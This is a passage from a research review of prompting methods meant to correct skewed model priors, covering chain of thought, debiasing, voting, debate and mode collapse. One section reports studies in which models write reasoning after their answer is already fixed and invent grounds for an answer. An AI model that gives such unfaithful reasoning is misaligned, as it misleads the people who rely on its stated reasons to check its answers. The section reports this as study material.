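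If the Task line were unrelated to the answer, the three lines about the person would match the three failures only once in 1,140 times. But the match does not prove that the line caused the answer, because a model already likely to recommend walking may also be more likely to describe the task in terms of the person. A researcher could test the two explanations by writing the Task line for the model, in both wordings, and comparing the answers.

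After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model corrected itself in 53 of 54 cases without STAR, but in only two of four with it. Jo suggests that a complete argument for the wrong answer makes correction harder, though four cases are too few to establish this. The same mechanism would explain such an effect, since later tokens also depend on the mistaken reasoning.

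### STAR inside a longer prompt

Jo's follow-up used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line STAR prompt, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat test. Jo then tested STAR within the coaching system's own prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. With that prompt, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

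Jo attributes the drop to answer-first ordering, in which a model states its conclusion before its reasoning. The long prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities". In a separate manual test, a response began "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the STAR steps, recognised too late to change its opening answer that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

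The counts from the main experiment fit this explanation poorly. In the trials that scored 0 per cent, no response mentioned the requirement. If the model had simply answered too early and then reasoned properly, the requirement should have appeared later in the response, as it did in the manual test. With the other profile, seven responses mentioned the requirement, but only two of those recommended driving. Four other responses correctly recommended driving without mentioning it.

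The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate, word limits and details of a career, any of which could have contributed to the errors. Jo did not test the prompt with only the answer-first instructions removed, which would have isolated their effect. The trials also ran without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it begins its visible answer. The order of the visible text might matter less with that setting on.

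Other research makes the ordering explanation plausible. Jo cites a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues in which strict output formats reduced reasoning performance by 10 to 30 per cent. Some formats require the model to fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning.

The rise from 85 to 100 per cent between the two Claude models does not show that STAR became more effective. The follow-up did not test Sonnet 4.6 with an empty system prompt, so the newer model may simply be better at the question. Jo acknowledges that both studies cover only one question and one family of models. Neither study includes a version of the question where walking is the right answer, so the results cannot show whether the models identified the requirement or just started to favour driving.

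### The prompts on paired questions

Li and colleagues tested their prompts on all 100 pairs in CORE-100. Four models answered both versions of each question seven times, with and without each prompt. The researchers preregistered the test of three prompts, fixing the analysis before they collected the data. They kept the counterfactual check separate because it hints at the contrast the benchmark measures.

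The table shows each model's selectivity without any of the prompts and the change that each prompt produced.

| Model | No added prompt | Chain of thought | Precondition listing | Goal decomposition | Counterfactual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
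| DeepSeek R1 | 0.84 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

With 12 comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance. The team used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Only goal decomposition on DeepSeek R1 remained significant, with its p-value rising from 0.0032 to 0.038. The next smallest p-value, for goal decomposition on GPT-OSS-120B, where the prompt had lowered selectivity, rose from 0.0102 to 0.112.

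Only DeepSeek R1, already among the most selective models, clearly improved, and the gain was small. It met requirements 3.3 percentage points more often, and its over-activation (acting on requirements that did not apply) fell by about 1 point.

The counterfactual check hurt DeepSeek R1's performance far more. When told to imagine that something was missing, the model often answered as if the requirement always applied. Over-activation rose by 31 points, which cut selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. Accuracy on questions where the requirement did apply changed by only 0.3 points, so a test of only those questions would have shown almost no effect.

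GPT-5.4's result fits the proposed mechanism least well. Almost all its missed requirements were of the car wash type, where an object has to be present. It got about 59 of 700 answers wrong on the versions where the requirement applied, and each of the four prompts asking it to work out conditions or steps reduced these errors by only about three. When the question stated the requirement, accuracy on these versions rose from 92 to 97 per cent, so the model could use the requirement when given it. The results include only its final choices, so they do not show whether it failed to write the requirement or wrote it and then ignored it.

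### How a benchmark score can mislead

The same team had earlier obtained more encouraging results from precondition listing on HOB, their first benchmark, and presented it as a possible remedy. The table shows the percentage of questions a model answered correctly in all ten trials.

| Model | All 500 questions | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
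| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

With the prompt, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose by 6.6 points, or 33 questions. It answered 42 more questions correctly where the requirement no longer applied and 5 more among the benchmark's other questions. But it answered 14 fewer correctly where the requirement did apply, which was the task the prompt was meant to improve.

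However, Llama had been applying requirements far too often, and the prompt reduced that error by more than it increased missed requirements. The average of the two right-hand columns rose from about 48 to 58 per cent. A user who mainly worries about missed requirements would still be worse off with the prompt.

HOB's pairs are only loosely matched, so they provide weak evidence for choosing between these interpretations. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question in HOB, but the same prompt lowered its selectivity on the more carefully matched pairs.

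The SaliTrap benchmark has a related problem, since it contains no feasible requests. Wu and colleagues added one of three instructions: to check first whether the task was feasible, to state explicitly whether it was feasible before proceeding, or to remember that the request might rest on an impossible premise. All three substantially increased how often two models avoided the traps, but the gains could partly come from models objecting more often to everything. The simple feasibility check worked best and the compulsory verdict worst, perhaps because the models wrote a routine verdict and then ignored it.

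### Why the results differ

The car wash experiment left more room for improvement than the paired test. Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly without help. On CORE-100, the four models tested with the prompts met 87 to 100 per cent of requirements without them, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the four, but it met 69 per cent of the presence requirements in CORE-100 with no added prompt, so its complete failure on the car wash question is a poor guide to how it handles similar questions.

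The model is also told to do different things. With STAR, it must state the task and then an action that achieves it, while with goal decomposition it must give steps or resources. Li and colleagues did not test STAR, and they used one wording of each method they did test. Their questions also required a choice between two labelled options, whereas Jo's model gave advice in its own words.

Both sets of results could be correct. STAR may produce the right answer to a question that a model otherwise always gets wrong, while similar prompts do little for the average question. Or STAR may have made Sonnet 4.5 favour driving regardless of the errand. Running STAR on both versions of the CORE-100 questions would show which is true.

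Li, Krishnan and Padman argue for the second kind of effect. They tested the same four types of prompt on ten models, using an earlier set of 100 scenarios and written answers. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on average when the requirement applied, but fell by 38 to 46 points when it did not. They conclude that the prompts make models mention the requirement whether or not it applies, and that mentioning it leads them to the cautious answer.

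The large reported losses probably overstate the harm. The study that reported them relied on one language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade everything. When people checked its grading of HOB answers, they disagreed with it most often on questions where the requirement no longer applied. In the CORE-100 test, where a program read the choices directly, the three main prompts changed over-activation by no more than 5 points.

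The evidence about mentions of the requirement is also weak. The team counted a mention when a response shared enough words with a description of the requirement, so they could have counted "the car need not be there" as a mention of "the car must be there". They report that at least 91 per cent of correct answers contained a mention, but 84 to 96 per cent of all answers did, so most correct answers would contain one even if mentions had no effect.

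### When step-by-step reasoning helps

Asking for a chain of thought is the most widely used of these methods, and how much it helps depends heavily on the task. Wan and colleagues compared immediate answers with step-by-step ones in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using AQuA (algebra problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and StrategyQA (questions that depend on several unstated facts).

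| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 21.7% → 34.3% | 29.1% → 48.0% | 24.4% → 52.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.1% → 69.0% | 70.5% → 74.2% | 62.3% → 76.6% |
| StrategyQA | 59.4% → 62.9% | 64.2% → 66.8% | 57.2% → 60.7% |
| StrategyQA with the facts supplied | 73.4% → 80.8% | 76.0% → 81.7% | 71.2% → 73.8% |

All three models gained most on algebra, where their immediate answers were not much better than guesses. Supplying the facts for StrategyQA raised accuracy more than asking for reasoning did. For Mistral and Llama, the facts also roughly doubled the benefit of reasoning.

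To explain the differences, the team measured how strongly a model favoured an answer before it wrote any reasoning, using the probabilities it gave each option. In an analysis of Mistral on CommonsenseQA, strong initial preferences tended to survive the chain of thought, whether they were right or wrong. When the initial preference was strong, the reasoning was also shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. A chain of thought may therefore help least when a model strongly favours the wrong answer from the start, which is when a remedy for imbalance is most needed.

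Long reasoning chains can also cause errors. Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports on models trained with over 23 million logic statements. Written reasoning helped when problems were varied and took only a few steps. When problems had little variety and needed many steps, models that answered directly did better by up to 50 percentage points. The paper notes that its models learned from fixed examples of reasoning, whereas many reasoning models develop their own through reinforcement learning. Most hidden requirements take only a step or two to infer, so overly long reasoning is unlikely to explain the weak results on CORE-100.

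### Reasoning written to fit an answer

All these prompts assume that the answer depends on the reasoning before it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test in which researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and ask the model for its answer. If the answer no longer changes after some point, the remaining sentences are probably post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the answer was already fixed before the model wrote them, even though they come before it in the text.

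Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such reasoning by reversing ordinary questions. If the answer to "Is X bigger than Y?" is yes, the answer to "Is Y bigger than X?" must be no. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions about topics like places, books and films, and asked 15 tuned models and one pretrained model to answer each question ten times, thinking step by step.

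A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean at least 5 points towards yes or no. And the question with lower accuracy had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude most random mistakes and pick out cases where the model seems to have given its default answer.

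In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents and wrongly answered no again. Across 200 trials of each question, it answered no to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time.

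| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The problem was rare in the reasoning models, but more reasoning did not always reduce it. It became slightly more common in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the model had a larger thinking budget. On some questions, the model went from responding that it lacked information to inventing grounds for an answer.

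Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not proved that the models settled on an answer before reasoning. Reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might lead to a different answer. In many pairs, the model did give different facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in a median of 18 per cent of unfaithful pairs across eight models, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which differences in recall cannot explain. The team also found signs of the yes or no preference in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

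The experiment does not trace these preferences to training frequencies. Llama 3.1 70B, which was only pretrained, had a rate of 3.25 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, so later training is not the only source. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using a chain of thought to identify unreliable answers, but not to certify that an answer is correct.

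## Instructions to avoid bias, self-review and voting

Prompts that ask for the goal and conditions of a problem do not mention bias. A user can also tell the model to avoid bias, show it balanced examples, have it review its own reasoning, or collect several answers and keep the most common one. Most tests of the prompts that mention bias concern social stereotypes, while most studies of voting use mathematics, science or law.

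### Instructions and balanced examples

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether prompts change the gender bias that a model already has. They used Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, with 3,160 WinoBias sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people with different occupations. They first measured which person each model found more probable as a continuation, then asked it outright, with and without solved examples. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated:

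occupation bias = how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male − how often when it is female

The overall bias is the average absolute value of these 40 numbers. The correlation between the 40 numbers before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for every model, and at least 0.97 when the prompt asked for a chain of thought.

A prompt can reduce bias even when the biases with and without it are highly correlated. Suppose four occupations have biases of +40, +20, −20 and −40 points, and a prompt halves them all. The average size of the bias falls from 30 to 15, but the correlation between the old and new numbers is still 1. The table therefore gives both measures for Llama 3 8B, along with its accuracy on sentences where the grammar allows only one answer.

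| Method | Accuracy, matches stereotype | Accuracy, against stereotype | Overall bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 98.4% | 91.5% | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 98.5% | 89.8% | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | 98.4% | 89.6% | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first | 91.4% | 89.3% | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Counter-stereotype with "most" | 95.4% | 96.6% | 9.3 | −0.47 |
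| Counter-stereotype with "all" | 80.5% | 95.4% | 18.1 | −0.62 |

The direct instruction reduced the overall bias by only 2 points. The placeholder method, which puts the question in neutral terms before restoring the original words, reduced it by 22 points but lowered accuracy by 7 points on sentences that match the stereotype.

The counter-stereotypes are statements such as "most flutists are men", placed before the question. They reversed the direction of the bias, which is why the correlations are negative. When the statements used "all" instead of "most", the model misread nearly a fifth of the sentences that match the stereotype, so the prompt had largely replaced one default assumption with another. Statements with "most" raised average accuracy by about a point. Neutral statements, such as one that all people are alive, had almost no effect on the bias.

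No method worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups. The "all" counter-stereotype reversed the bias in Mistral and both Llama models, but Falcon's correlation stayed at 0.87. With placeholders, the correlation was 0.88 or higher for every model except Llama 3 8B.

To test balanced examples, the team gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 solved problems. They varied how often each occupation appeared and whether the answers followed the stereotype, went against it or mixed the two. The correlation was at least 0.90 in every case, but the size of the bias changed. With 100 mixed examples divided equally among occupations, bias fell from 27.8 to 18.3 points, while accuracy fell from 94.9 to 83.1 per cent. Some of the mixed examples had "Unknown" as the right answer, which may have led the model to avoid answering clear questions. The lowest bias, 15.1 points, came from 100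 counter-stereotypical examples that featured the most biased occupations most often.

Instruction tuning barely changed the pattern of biases in Mistral and Falcon, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. This suggests that the biases come from pretraining, but Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim and did not count how often occupations and pronouns were paired in any training text.

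Warnings about other biases can also fail. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions to question a particular mental shortcut lowered accuracy by 4.4 per cent for judgment biases and 1.1 per cent for information-processing biases. Telling a model to ignore whether a conclusion is true also did little to help it judge entailment.

### Finding and rewriting biased sentences

A more elaborate method has the model edit the prompt before answering it. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, repeat three steps until the model finds no more bias:

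1. Split the prompt into sentences and have the model judge whether each one contains a cognitive bias.
2. Have it name the kind of bias in each sentence it has marked.
3. Have it rewrite those sentences accordingly.

The team tested this by adding misleading sentences to questions about finance, medicine and law. These included claims that most people chose the wrong option and that it made up 70 per cent of the answers in the dataset, and a threat of severe punishment for wrongly choosing what was in fact the correct option. The table shows accuracy when a prompt contained several of these biases and the model had to judge whether a statement from a US central bank meeting favoured tighter or looser policy.

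| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt left as it was | 1.6% | 19.0% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| Warning about bias | 6.2% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased and unbiased examples | 24.8% | 8.0% | 64.8% | 78.2% |
| Rewriting in one step | 45.6% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Three steps, repeated | 84.8% | 96.0% | 89.8% | 83.2% |

The three-step method did best with all four models, though by only one point for Llama 3.1 8B. A warning also helped every model, but left GPT-3.5 wrong on almost every question. Contrasting examples helped two models and hurt the other two.

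The test favours rewriting because the bias is in sentences that a model can remove, all of which point to the wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues did not include prompts in which the majority opinion was useful evidence, so the results do not show whether the method would delete such evidence too. A bias from training data is also harder to edit out. For example, the car wash question includes a true statement about distance but no misleading statement to remove.

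### Asking a model to review its reasoning

A bias from training may leave traces in a chain of thought, which the model can then check. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in the reasoning behind wrong answers to BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions cannot be answered from the text. Three people read 300 of the reasoning chains and found that 85 per cent repeated a stereotype as the main justification, and 74 per cent introduced information that was not in the question.

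The team wrote a review prompt based on these two faults. The model first answers the question. It then receives the question again, along with its own reasoning, definitions of "stereotype repetition" and "irrelevant information", and instructions to evaluate the reasoning and give a corrected answer.

The researchers tried this on two small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In StereoSet, another of their tests, the model chooses the description that best fits a person when the text supports none of them. In BOLD, the model continues a sentence from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o judges whether the continuation is stereotypical. The bias score measures how much a model's answers favour the stereotyped group over its counterpart, or the reverse, and the ideal score is 0.

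| Test and measure | Qwen 7B version | Llama 8B version |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, text gives no answer: accuracy | 84.3% → 91.0% | 78.9% → 87.0% |
| BBQ, text gives no answer: bias | 6.6 → 3.3 | 7.9 → 4.0 |
| BBQ, text gives the answer: accuracy | 86.2% → 84.3% | 90.5% → 89.1% |
| BBQ, text gives the answer: bias | 5.9 → 3.7 | 7.5 → 6.0 |
| StereoSet: accuracy | 57.2% → 57.5% | 54.3% → 59.3% |
| StereoSet: bias | 5.1 → 4.0 | 6.3 → 4.1 |
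| BOLD: continuations without stereotypes | 79.0% → 83.5% | 75.5% → 80.8% |

Bias fell on every test that measured it. Accuracy fell slightly on BBQ questions that the text does answer, which suggests that the review sometimes led the models to reject a sound inference. Averaged over these questions and those the text doesn't answer, accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the Qwen version and 3.4 for the Llama version. Switching a random share of answers to "unknown" would have lost far more accuracy on the answerable questions than it gained on the others.

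StereoSet cannot detect excessive caution, because its right answer is always "unknown". The definitions also describe faults the researchers had already found in answers to BBQ, so the prompt may help less with biases nobody has studied in this way. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes the question in its title as a general alternative that does not require knowing the bias in advance.

### Biases that reasoning reduces or enlarges

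Both methods depend on the model's reasoning, which does not affect every bias in the same way. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* asked models to pair words with social groups, such as career words with men's or women's names. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype.

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
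|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The same study then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. For example, "cause" often occurs near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "peace". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model. This suggests that reasoning reduced the stereotypes because later training had taught some models to avoid them, not because reasoning generally weakens associations learned from frequent pairings.

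*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on gender questions from four benchmarks, where the right answer was always "unknown". On BBQ, a chain of thought raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43 to 76 per cent. On SocioEconomicQA, a newer benchmark, it lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ from 85 to 68 per cent. On StereoSet, QwQ chose "unknown" equally often with and without a chain of thought, but with one, the preference for the stereotype among its other answers doubled.

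Pearman and colleagues suspect that some gains come from familiarity with the tests, since models sometimes reproduced text from other BBQ questions word for word. Familiarity cannot explain all the gains, because Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also improved on SocioEconomicQA, the only one of the four tests to appear after the models' training data ended.

Reasoning can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one asked. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. With reasoning on, models tended to apply their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating the group's opinion, and their estimates sometimes became substantially worse.

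### The arithmetic of voting

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces a single chain of thought with a vote:

1. Send the same prompt several times, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the chains to differ.
2. Take the final answer from each chain and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the most frequent answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent.

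Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 11 samples, at least six must be right for the vote to be right. The probability of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of:

C(11, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>11 − k</sup>

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. For p = 0.6, the six terms are 0.221, 0.236, 0.177, 0.089, 0.027 and 0.004, which add up to about 0.75.

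| Each sample is right | Vote of 11 is right | Vote of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting moves the result towards the answer the model already gives most often. It corrects occasional errors, but when the model moderately favours a wrong answer, voting makes an error nearly certain.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will usually come first. But a strong prior concentrates the wrong answers on one common alternative, as when GPT-4 decoded "otters" as "others", and that alternative then gets more votes than the right answer.

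### Why a shared prior limits the vote

The samples all come from the same weights and prompt, so a prior that produces a wrong answer in one also produces wrong answers in the others. For example, a model might be right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only because its prior helps on some questions and leads to wrong answers on the rest.

| Questions | Share of the test | Single sample | Vote of 11 |
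|---|---|---|---|
| Prior helps | 60% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Prior misleads | 40% | 15% | 0.3% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 60.1% |

If the model had a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the vote would score 75 per cent. Here voting gains almost nothing, because it reinforces the model's most common answer to each question, whether right or wrong.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of votes that are right:

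variance = p(1 − p) ÷ N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. In the example above, ρ is 0.56, so the bracket equals 6.6 for 11 votes. The variance is therefore higher than it would be with two independent votes. Adding more votes cannot reduce it below p(1 − p)ρ.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, drawing 64 samples per question from two small models. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 66 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34 to 37 per cent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 per cent for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses.

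Agreement among the samples was also an unreliable sign that an answer was right. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 per cent for Llama.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For six wrong answers, that chance is 100 per cent if all are the same and 40 per cent if they split evenly between two values. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points.

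However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on the main mathematics test for models with and without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but this did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

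Voting can have opposite effects on different tests of the same bias. When Luo and colleagues compared it with their review prompt, voting lowered both models' bias scores on BBQ but raised them on StereoSet, from 5.1 to 6.1 for the Qwen version and from 6.3 to 7.2 for the Llama version.

### Mixing models and rewording the question

A vote among different models is more useful if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

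Whether majority voting helps depends on what it is compared with. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but the vote scored nearly 10 points above the 15 models' average of about 75 per cent. Voting can therefore still help a user who does not know which model is best, though a user who does know is better off using that model alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more between models that share a developer or architecture, and also between models that are individually more accurate. A vote among the strongest models may therefore help less than expected, even when they come from different developers.

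Amin and colleagues give a formula for averaging k numerical estimates that shows which errors mixing can reduce:

expected squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V ÷ k

V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the random parts of the errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose a model overestimates by 10 points on average, and its random errors are independent with a variance of 16. The expected squared error is 116 for one estimate and still about 100 for the average of a hundred. Mixing models can lower the first term only if their biases differ enough to offset one another.

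In a toxicity task, mixing similar-sized models from different families reduced errors modestly but consistently, though the mixture was often worse than the best single model. Mixing sizes within a family or adding randomness to one model's answers helped little.

Changing the question is another way to make the votes less alike. The simplest change is to reorder the answer options, which removes a preference for an option's position, such as the first, but not a preference for its content. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), voting over eight orders corrected few errors. Even when reproductions of the Jev system gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was right only 30 to 66 per cent of the time.

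Changing a question works better if the change removes the cue that triggers the prior. Explicit Inductive Inference does this by changing the names in an entailment question, and a new setting does the same for a well-known puzzle. A paraphrase that keeps the famous characters or the misleading distance would probably help much less.

### Debate between copies

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The final answer usually comes from a vote.

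*Debate or Vote* (2025) models each copy as assigning a probability to the right answer and updating it by Bayes' rule after reading the other copies' answers. Under the paper's assumptions, this probability is a martingale, meaning that each round of debate leaves it unchanged on average. A copy that starts at 40 per cent may end higher or lower, but the average across many debates is still 40 per cent. Most of the benefit of debate then comes from the vote, which the user could have taken without any discussion.

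Real copies may not meet those assumptions, since one might notice a flaw that the others missed. But they can also all receive the same misleading prompt. In the finance test by Lyu and colleagues, debate did not raise any of the four models' average accuracy across the planted biases, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 62 to 50 per cent.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) suggests judging any method that replaces the majority answer by counting rescues, where a right answer replaces a wrong one, separately from regressions, where the reverse happens. If a method makes 40 rescues and 30 regressions on 1,000 questions, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, although 70 answers have changed between right and wrong. In the paper's experiments, methods that choose among the sampled answers often failed because none of the samples was right. A strong prior makes this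 more likely, and when it happens, only a method that produces a new answer can help.

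## Correcting errors while keeping varied output

A majority vote returns one answer, which suits an algebra problem but not a request for twenty different jokes. Other corrections can cause similar losses because they move a model away from its default behaviour, which is often what the user needs.

Generative flexibility is a model's ability to vary its output when many answers are acceptable and still give the usual answer when it is right. To measure variety, researchers send the same request many times and calculate how much the outputs differ, or what share of the acceptable answers appears. To test whether the model still gives the usual answer when it should, they can compare its accuracy on ordinary cases with and without the correction.

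A correction can reduce either accuracy or variety. A template that forces every reply through the same four steps may leave accuracy unchanged but make the replies more alike. An instruction to look for hidden requirements can cause over-activation, where the model applies a requirement that isn't relevant. For example, it may recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, even though buying one doesn't require having the car there.

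### How preference training can narrow output

After preference training, models often give nearly the same response every time, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comes partly from typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar, predictable text.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a preference dataset. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. They then calculated how probable each response was under two pretrained models. For each standard deviation by which one response was more probable than the other, its odds of a higher helpfulness rating rose by 42 to 47 per cent. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and a typical response may also be clearer.

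The team shows in four steps how this preference would change a model. Let π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives response y to prompt x.

1. Write the reward as r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α log π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) + ε(x). The first term is the response's real merit, the second is the bonus for typical text, and the third is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt.
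2. Preference training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained model. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.
3. The known solution to this problem is π*(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β).
4. Substitute the reward from the first step. The noise cancels, and the typicality term becomes another power of π<sub>ref</sub>.

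The result is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)<sup>γ</sup> × exp(r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the original distribution. If three jokes are equally good, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then γ is 3, so the model cubes each joke's probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

| Joke | Pretrained model | β = 0.25, γ = 3 | β = 0.1, γ = 6 |
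|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |

The same formula applies when one answer is better than the others. If C were the right answer to a question and β were 0.25, C would need a reward advantage of 0.23 over A to become equally probable. Typicality bias raises the required advantage to 0.69. Preference training can therefore strengthen an imbalance that came from pretraining.

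The size of this effect in real models is uncertain. The team estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so the data support a positive α but do not give a value for γ.

Preference training is also only one possible cause of mode collapse. The team measured the diversity of a 70-billion-weight model's poems after each training stage, on a scale where 100 per cent means completely dissimilar. Diversity fell from 45.4 per cent in the pretrained model to 20.8 after instruction tuning and 10.8 after preference training, so most of the loss occurred during instruction tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study with the opposite result, in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Which stage reduces diversity more may depend on the model and its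 data.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized Sampling is a prompt that asks for several responses and the probability of each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The user or a program then picks from the set. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 10 per cent, and lower thresholds produce more varied output.

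Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply to each kind of request, so it answers a request for a joke with the most typical joke and a request for a distribution with a distribution. They prove that such a distribution could reproduce the pretrained model's probabilities exactly if the model can state those probabilities accurately. Whether it can must be tested by experiment.

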